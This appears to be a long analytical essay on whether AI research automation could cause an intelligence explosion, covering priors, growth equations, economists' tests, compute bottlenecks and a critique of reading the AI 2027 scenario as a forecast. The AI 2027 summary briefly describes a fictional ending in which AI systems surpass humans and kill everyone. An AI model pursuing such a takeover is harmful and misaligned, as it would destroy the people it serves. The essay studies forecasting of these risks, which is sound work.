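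An event can have enormous consequences and still be likely, though people sometimes call a claim extraordinary because of its consequences. The Sun, for example, will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day. Size matters indirectly, because an enormous change often requires many separate things to happen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to have been tempted to treat size itself as a reason for doubt. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He called this a "reluctant view" because the implications were so large that he felt dwarfed by them, but he didn't lower the number to make it more comfortable.

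Rarity is a better reason for a low prior, but how rare an event seems depends on the reference class, just as whether it conflicts with known trends depends on the trend chosen. A commenter on Thorstad's argument chose the acceleration of economic growth over thousands of years, and saw nothing extraordinary in expecting it to continue. Economists still dispute whether growth accelerated continuously over that period or went through a few separate eras, each with a fairly steady rate.

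### Karnofsky's lighter burden

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had tried to work out the burden of proof a year before Thorstad's working paper. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but thought that transformative AI within a few decades was less extraordinary than it sounds. He used the term for AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He estimated the chance that such AI would arrive at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

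Karnofsky began with the objection that had held him back most. He was claiming a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, though only one of perhaps 100,000 centuries can be. He replied that this century is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. If people are likely to found a civilisation across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, a typical century among them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. To raise that to 15 to 30%, Karnofsky needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, and he acknowledged that he still bore a burden of proof.

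He based a much lighter burden of proof on an Open Philanthropy report that used almost no information about AI itself. It considered only how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they had invested and that they had not yet succeeded. Success in the next few decades would be unlikely if people had been failing for thousands of years, but the field dates only from 1956, and investment was rising so fast that the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. The report's best guess was an 8% chance of success by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.

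Karnofsky concluded that AI enthusiasts had gone through one clear period of excessive optimism, rather than a long series of them as some sceptics believe. He cited a review of past forecasts, which found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts afterwards expected it in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks.

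He also complained that many sceptical arguments are too general, because somebody may live in the most important century and people who dismiss every wild claim would fail to notice. This is a fair objection to ignoring evidence but a poor one to starting with a low prior, since any sensible rule about rare events will mislead the few people who experience one. People who assume that their lottery ticket has lost are nearly always right, and they can still change their minds after checking the numbers.

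In a 2022 email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Karnofsky wrote that specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent". He was in effect asking sceptics for evidence, just as Thorstad asks believers for it.

Karnofsky and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to, because most of Karnofsky's priors concern whether AI will become able to do research, and Thorstad is willing to grant roughly that it will. He doubts that intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace, and an estimate based on how long people have been trying to build AI can't be used to predict what would happen after they succeed.

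### Giving up the extreme version

Some philosophers have answered Thorstad by defending a weaker claim. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk at the University of Hong Kong's AI & Humanity Lab, calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but defends as credible the idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. The lab's notice doesn't name the speaker, who was probably Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University. In July 2025, Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper on the same theme that he wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought. They separate a weak hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend, though they think the strong one deserves serious attention too.

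*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports Thorstad's suspicion of hyperbolic curves, since growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. But it also describes an intermediate case, in which growth is faster than exponential yet never becomes infinite.

A claim is at least as probable as any stronger claim that implies it. The same person could therefore give a probability of 0.1% to AI systems becoming at least a thousand times more capable within a few years, and 10% to their becoming at least ten times more capable. People who seem to disagree about priors may be discussing different hypotheses. Anyone who falls back on the weaker claim can't then use evidence for a tenfold gain to support a thousandfold one.

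Thorstad welcomes arguments about the dangers of AI that don't rely on the strong hypothesis, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves more slowly, competitors have more time to catch up and people have more time to react. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to explain how they could do catastrophic harm. And if the danger is further off, there is less reason to act now, because today's safety research might not apply to future AI.

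### Patel on mathematics and AI research

On 13 November 2026, by coincidence the day von Foerster's curve reached infinity, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his case for near-term superintelligence, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel (2026) expected AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

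Patel had changed his mind in about three months, largely because of mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask profound new questions or open up new fields. This is a serious gap in mathematics, because mathematicians value new concepts more than settled conjectures. AI companies, by contrast, want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone understands why, so a system that tried thousands of combinations of existing ideas would be very useful to them.

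His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers had seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Perhaps a tireless AI system would have, but it is easy to pick out the right combination of ideas afterwards. An AI system in 2015 would also have had to test many wrong combinations. Testing an idea in AI research can require an expensive training run, while a computer can check a finished proof cheaply.

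Readers sent objections, and Patel (2026) answered them eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, Jim, who used AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he predicted that AI systems with a narrow talent for AI research would make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

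Cindy Wu made a more damaging objection. Researchers first need a score worth improving, and most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI systems can't game. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text unseen in training. Others might be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that better learning methods tend to spread, as the transformer did from translation to images. That is true of the famous methods, but spreading is what made them famous, and methods that improved only one score are easy to forget.

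Wu had also said that much of the work is producing data. In a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, Patel found that between 2019 and 2026 better data improved pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, more than better model designs did. This seems to support Wu, but the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Patel considers this ordinary machine learning work that AI systems could take over.

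Patel's evidence is mostly about whether AI can automate AI research. The record in mathematics is strong evidence that it can, but weaker evidence about how much progress would follow. Patel expects AI systems to find "a ton of low-hanging fruit", and Thorstad agrees that falling research productivity may not prevent progress a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Six years of progress in one year is much more than that phrase suggests. Patel could still be right about it, even if the easy discoveries then ran out, but he would need separate evidence for a thousandfold increase.

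### Scepticism without a knockdown argument

Dan Williams (November 2026) is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and, like Thorstad, starts from a low prior. His reason for this "default scepticism" is that crazy things rarely happen, and believers are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. But he thinks responsible sceptics have to accept how fast AI is improving, and shouldn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities have some mysterious source that machines can't copy.

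He also reports a reason to be wary of low priors in this field. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. Someone who had said 50% would have given that result about twenty times the probability. This should reduce trust in the superforecasters' expectations about AI capabilities, though this forecast was not about an intelligence explosion.

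Williams knows of no knockdown argument against the believers, and concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right. That rules out a probability of zero, but is compatible with 1% or 30%. Neither side needs a conclusive argument to hold a view about how likely something is. Williams thinks the mere possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Whether it should depends on the stakes as well as the probability.

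He also argues that the sceptics' reasons count at most against the speed and scale of the change, and that the best of them don't challenge its direction. This fairly describes the paper by Thorstad, who grants that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only how far and how fast it would go from there. But speed and scale distinguish an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress. If AI made research three times faster and the gains then levelled off, the believers would have been right about the direction, but there would have been no explosion.

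Some people who doubt that AI will advance quickly now give probabilities high enough that they would have been taken for believers a few years ago. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to even odds, but it would raise a reader's prior of 0.1% only to 0.4%.

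## Economists' tests and growth models: turning the hypothesis into numbers

People can assign an intelligence explosion prior probabilities as different as 0.1% and 20% and still agree on how it would affect data that are already being collected. Some economists have searched national statistics for signs that runaway growth is approaching. Others have estimated how much each advance in AI helps produce the next, which is close to testing Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

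### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus treated the Singularity as a claim about economic growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he released as a working paper in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil had put forward a quantitative theory in a 2001 essay but was reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth in *The Singularity Is Near*.

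Nordhaus considered two ways in which better computers could make growth accelerate across the whole economy, one of which depends on what people buy. Suppose productivity grows 10% a year in computing and 1% a year everywhere else. Overall productivity then grows about 1.5% a year if people spend 5% of their money on computing, and 5.5% if they spend half. Growth therefore speeds up if people spend a larger share on computing as it gets cheaper, which requires the elasticity above one that Quiggin wrote about. If they spend a smaller share, industries where productivity grows slowly, such as nursing and haircuts, come to dominate spending, and growth slows.

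The other depends on how easily machines can replace workers. If they can do so easily, firms buy so many machines as their prices fall that a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. Output then depends less and less on workers, whom the economy can't produce, and more and more on machines, which add to output and so help pay for still more machines. If machines are poor substitutes, the shortage of workers limits output, and cheap computing adds little to growth.

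Nordhaus worked out what statistics should show if a Singularity were approaching, and compared this with the record, mostly for the United States.

| What he measured | If a Singularity were approaching | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on products with the fastest productivity growth | Rising | No such shift |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising |
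| Capital compared with output | Growing faster and faster | No |
| Share of information technology in all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising |
| Wages | Growing faster and faster | No |

In this model, wages rise each year even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, because total income grows faster than that share shrinks.

Most of the tests gave evidence against a Singularity. For the two that gave evidence for one, Nordhaus extended the recent trends and found that these would take roughly a century to reach the levels at which growth explodes. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

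Nordhaus made a vague hypothesis testable by naming the statistics that would have to change and the direction of each change, so anyone can check them again in ten years. The tests are much better at detecting a slow transformation than a sudden one, though. AI companies are a small part of the economy, and AI systems could be improving one another very fast in a few data centres before wages or productivity changed. If an intelligence explosion were a year away, the statistics might look almost the same as if none were coming, so their likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

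Nordhaus's data also predate the current AI boom. AI's effect on the wider economy still seems small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which would be useful but far short of a Singularity.

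Later economists have mostly asked what would follow if AI could do nearly all work. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, found that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without explosive economic growth, at least for a while.

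Other economists expect tasks that resist automation, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) call "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, to hold back explosive growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* accepts their method for measuring how much past growth came from automation, but doubts that it will change optimists' minds about the future. It objects that their model has new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, when in practice companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks holding back the rest. The objection is reasonable, but companies could still fail to remove those bottlenecks.

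### One equation, three futures

The models that economists use for AI research mostly come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is increasing, and k sets the overall speed. The returns exponent, r, determines how much progress speeds up as A rises. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r.

When r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last (about 15% longer for r = 0.8). When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last (about 19% less for r = 1.3), and the doubling times shrink so fast that A becomes infinite at a finite date.

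Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The three cases then look like this:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After six months | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| After one year | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.28 |
| After two years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| After three years | 10 | 20 | 2,154 |

With r = 1.3, A becomes infinite after three years and four months. Yet after six months the highest value of A is only about 7% above the lowest, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely.

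It is even harder in practice, because nobody knows k either. If k is 0.93 instead of 1, the curve with r = 1.3 passes through the same point at six months as the exponential curve. After three years it reaches about 410, while the exponential reaches 20. Someone who had measured progress only at the start and at six months could not tell the two curves apart. More frequent measurements would help, because the curves bend differently, but the difference is tiny over six months.

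Six months of steady exponential progress is not evidence against a coming explosion, nor is six months of slight acceleration evidence for one.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists try to get round this by estimating r from its causes. They start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures the return to adding researchers, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times faster. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is above 0, that rate falls as A rises.

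So far the model describes human research. To apply it to AI, suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much work they get out of each unit of computing power. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the effective number of researchers is

L = C × A

Twice as efficient software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

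dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which is k in the simpler equation. The returns exponent is therefore

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away when r is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β (many papers write this as λ/β > 1). The ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, when both have been growing steadily. If doubling effort more than doubles efficiency, the improved software supplies more than enough researchers for the next doubling, and progress speeds up.

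The two conditions are equivalent, but r and the ratio are different quantities. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the ratio is still 2 but r is only 1.1. Some papers also use the letter r for the ratio, so readers can easily mistake an estimate of one for an estimate of the other.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is above zero, but preventing an explosion requires β to be at least as large as λ. In his example of computer chips, research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. The ratio of λ to β is therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though research productivity fell. This doesn't show that an explosion in chip technology was possible, because chips did not design themselves in those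 years and new ones need expensive factories.

An increase in A in this model means that AI systems do more work, not that they become more intelligent. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this makes it a model of a labour explosion. He thinks it may give a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also use their research to make themselves smarter. That seems reasonable if their research can substitute for everything else the process needs. If computing power or data runs short, the model may be too optimistic.

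### Ord on growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result comes from the form of the equation and doesn't hold for all faster-than-exponential growth.

He replaced A^r with other functions. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Starting from a value of about 2.7, A passes 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. No equation in the A^r family produces this kind of growth, because A log A rises faster than A but more slowly than A^1.01 once A is large enough.

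Few functions fall in that gap, so Ord would have considered it a minor point if AI research were continuous. But each round of the feedback loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose that each round adds A² to A, starting from 1. The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. If each round takes six months, A passes three million in two and a half years. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If A instead grew continuously, at a rate of A² per six months, it would become infinite in six months.

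A true singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, then ten rounds take about 3 years and a thousand take about 7.5, but the total eventually exceeds any limit. Solomonoff's halving sequence does shrink fast enough. Without this condition, A can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round. With it, the size of the improvements hardly matters, because even adding 1 to A in each round, or an amount that shrinks slowly, is enough.

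Ord thinks AI companies are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI systems good at research, and the gains from improving them alone would soon run out. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly begin as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI systems took over the work and shortened each generation, settle into much faster exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

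This would still be an intelligence explosion as most people use the term, since AI could far surpass human ability during the fast phase. Ord's result matters more for people who try to calculate a date from the curve. Suppose some measure of capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Fitting the usual equation to these numbers gives an r above 1 and a date at which A becomes infinite. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A never becomes infinite, and the date is an artefact of the equation.

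Ord also addressed the problem of scale that Chalmers had conceded. A change of scale can alter whether growth looks faster than exponential, but usually not whether it reaches infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. An exception is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures. This length could become infinite only because a system had become perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind, even if it remained worse than people at other things.

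He also shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because weak returns now could become strong later, or the reverse. He still counts an estimate above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and an estimate below it as some evidence against. But small differences near the threshold can greatly change the outcome, and the available measurements are rough. He suggests that AI companies also report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds are getting shorter and how close they are to a minimum length.

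### How close is AI research to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues made one of the most explicit attempts to estimate the strength of the loop. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Unlike the model above, theirs does not require AI systems to do all the research. There is such an acceleration if

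return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β. One estimate of it comes from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. It is estimated to have roughly tripled every year, and the number of staff at leading companies and the number of chips available for experiments have grown at about the same rate. This gives a return of about 1, which is the threshold for research that AI systems do entirely by themselves.

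Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Judging by how scores on the index relate to computing power, tripling efficiency appears to add about 7 points. From this, they calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

They then roughly estimated the real figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required about a ninefold gain.

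The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. A gain on engineers' tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones.

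The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. A more recent study by Anson Ho, which Cunningham and colleagues list but did not use in their calculation, found that efficiency improves tenfold each year when all stages of development are counted. If research effort still triples every year, the return to research is then about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they estimated. But research effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again, so readers who accept the model could still disagree about whether the estimate exceeds it.

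Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine authors, were just as cautious in a July 2026 note with the same title as the paper (Whitfill and Cunningham 2026). They called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They saw several ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out, but did not think the evidence for any of them was overwhelming, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A measurement of how much an increase in capability raises the rate of algorithmic progress, which they consider the most uncertain relationship, would change their views most. The full paper proposes a randomised trial that would give researchers access to models of different ability. If one extra point on the index reliably gave 15% more research, their present conclusion would be wrong.

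### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers need to run experiments, and OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for these rather than for final training runs. If extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

Suppose labour and computing power matter equally and are poor substitutes, so research output is 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E), where L is labour and E is the computing power available for experiments. If both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing labour alone a hundredfold raises output only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If the two are good substitutes, there may be no such ceiling.

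*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the companies' use of each responded to prices. The two were substitutes in one version of the model, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to study the best AI models. The data were too limited to choose between the versions, and the companies had never had anything like unlimited research labour.

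Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses the transformer as an example of a breakthrough that helps only at large scale. AI researchers who could run only small experiments might never notice such an idea. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power. A company with 100 units of computing power then gains nothing from raising the quality of its algorithms above 100. An explosion in software alone would stop there until somebody built more chips.

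### Why the estimates disagree

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Better capability lets AI systems take over more research tasks, and better efficiency lets them do more work on the tasks they already have. Tadepalli found that an explosion in software requires both to improve fast enough. It won't happen if AI systems can do every task but are too expensive to run, or if they are very cheap but people still have to do some essential step.

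Tadepalli estimated that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but that efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate required. He ran simulations with many different values for the uncertain quantities, and 49% of them produced an explosion. That figure is a conditional probability rather than a forecast, because it depends on his model being right and includes no date. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so better data on the efficiency of the leading models could move the probability well above or below one half.

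The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion in November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they showed AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required more resources than the last. They also estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

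An increase in the research effort needed for each advance is evidence that β is above zero but, as the chip industry shows, not that it is as large as λ. Garicano and Imas would have reason to change their minds if that requirement rose more slowly than AI systems increased the research effort available. Spending data alone can't show whether this is happening, because a company may spend more on research when chips or salaries become more expensive or when investors offer it more money.

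Sceptics disagree about whether AI progress has accelerated. Smith reports that the writer Ramez Naam argued in September that there was no sign of it yet, about two months before Garicano and Imas accepted that it had. An acceleration could also come from spending rather than AI, so METR later tried to separate the two in its study of Anthropic.

Tom Davidson and his co-authors are more open to an explosion. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to several kinds of research that reinforce one another, and to the extra research funding that a growing economy can provide.

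Growth can explode even when no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause it. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Growth in either field alone would slow down, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. Even an accurate estimate for software alone could therefore miss an explosion.

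But the extra loops are slower because they depend on factories, power stations and investors. Davidson and his colleagues would have to expect slower growth if the links between fields turned out weak, for example if much better software did little to speed up chip design, or if companies couldn't turn higher revenue into more computing power. Co-author Anton Korinek is an economist who now leads research at Anthropic. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could trigger a large growth explosion within three years. The three years start when automation is complete, so the warning doesn't imply an explosion by 2029.

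Much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI systems, and ask them to publish it. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. This would be much cheaper than a randomised trial. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, that would be a good reason to doubt that adding a vast number of AI researchers could start an explosion on existing chips.

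## AI 2027: a scenario read as a forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by five writers in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It drew almost a million visitors within weeks, and many of them took it as a prediction for that year. The writers had claimed something weaker, but they were slow to make this prominent.

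The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

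### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its system Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it.

In March 2027, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Agent-3 lacks "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running, so OpenBrain uses it to build training exercises for that skill. In October,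 when a committee has to decide what to do about the company's newest system, the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead, and AI systems surpass all humans at all tasks by the end of the year and later kill everyone. In the other, people slow AI development and survive.

Even in AI 2027, an intelligence explosion therefore requires more than a large number of superhuman coders. AI systems must also acquire research taste within months.

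AI 2027 acknowledges that its evidence gets weaker after 2026. Up to the end of that year, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 it relies on estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research, which it describes as much less predictable. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, they would last until the end of 2031.

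### A most likely year

The authors called the scenario their "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. On the same page they called it one of many possible futures and compared it to the US military's wargames of a Taiwan invasion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the other authors' medians were later still. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely.

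The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and less to each later year. Their mode is 2027, but their median is the end of 2029, and they give an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong.

Writing AI 2027 forward, one period at a time, may also have made its story fast. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step can end up with an unlikely total length. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four, a story in which every step goes the most likely way lasts ten months. The chance of that is only about 0.6%, and the median total is 22 months.

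In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his date for the destruction of humanity. Lifland complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared the team's old mode with its newer medians and had implied that the team was once confident about 2027. He admitted that the team hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

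A comparison of medians still shows a shift to later dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers correctly reported that both had moved to later dates, but misreported how confident they had originally been.

### Why detail persuades

*AI 2027* makes so many specific claims that it was almost certain to get at least one wrong. Thirty claims that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 4% chance of all being true, and the scenario contains far more than thirty. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through a detailed case is valuable even if that case is unlikely.

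Readers often find a scenario more probable when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group put the average chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at about 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension at about 0.47%. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to picture.

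The spies, stolen models and worried officials in *AI 2027* may make its scenario seem more likely without adding evidence for it. A story can legitimately raise a reader's probability if it shows a route to the outcome that they had overlooked or resolves an apparent contradiction. But a reader whose estimate rises from 5% to 30% should be able to point to the argument or data that changed it.

Multiplying the chances of all the details gives the probability of this particular scenario. Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic by treating the result as the probability of any intelligence explosion. One could happen in many other ways, including ones in which China does not steal a model in February 2027.

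A scenario has some advantages over a bare probability. Its writers have to make their beliefs about chips, espionage and research speed fit together, and critics can say exactly which step they reject. People can also begin checking it early. A bare forecast of "20% by the end of 2027" can't be scored until then, but by February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could compare ten months of events with the scenario. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

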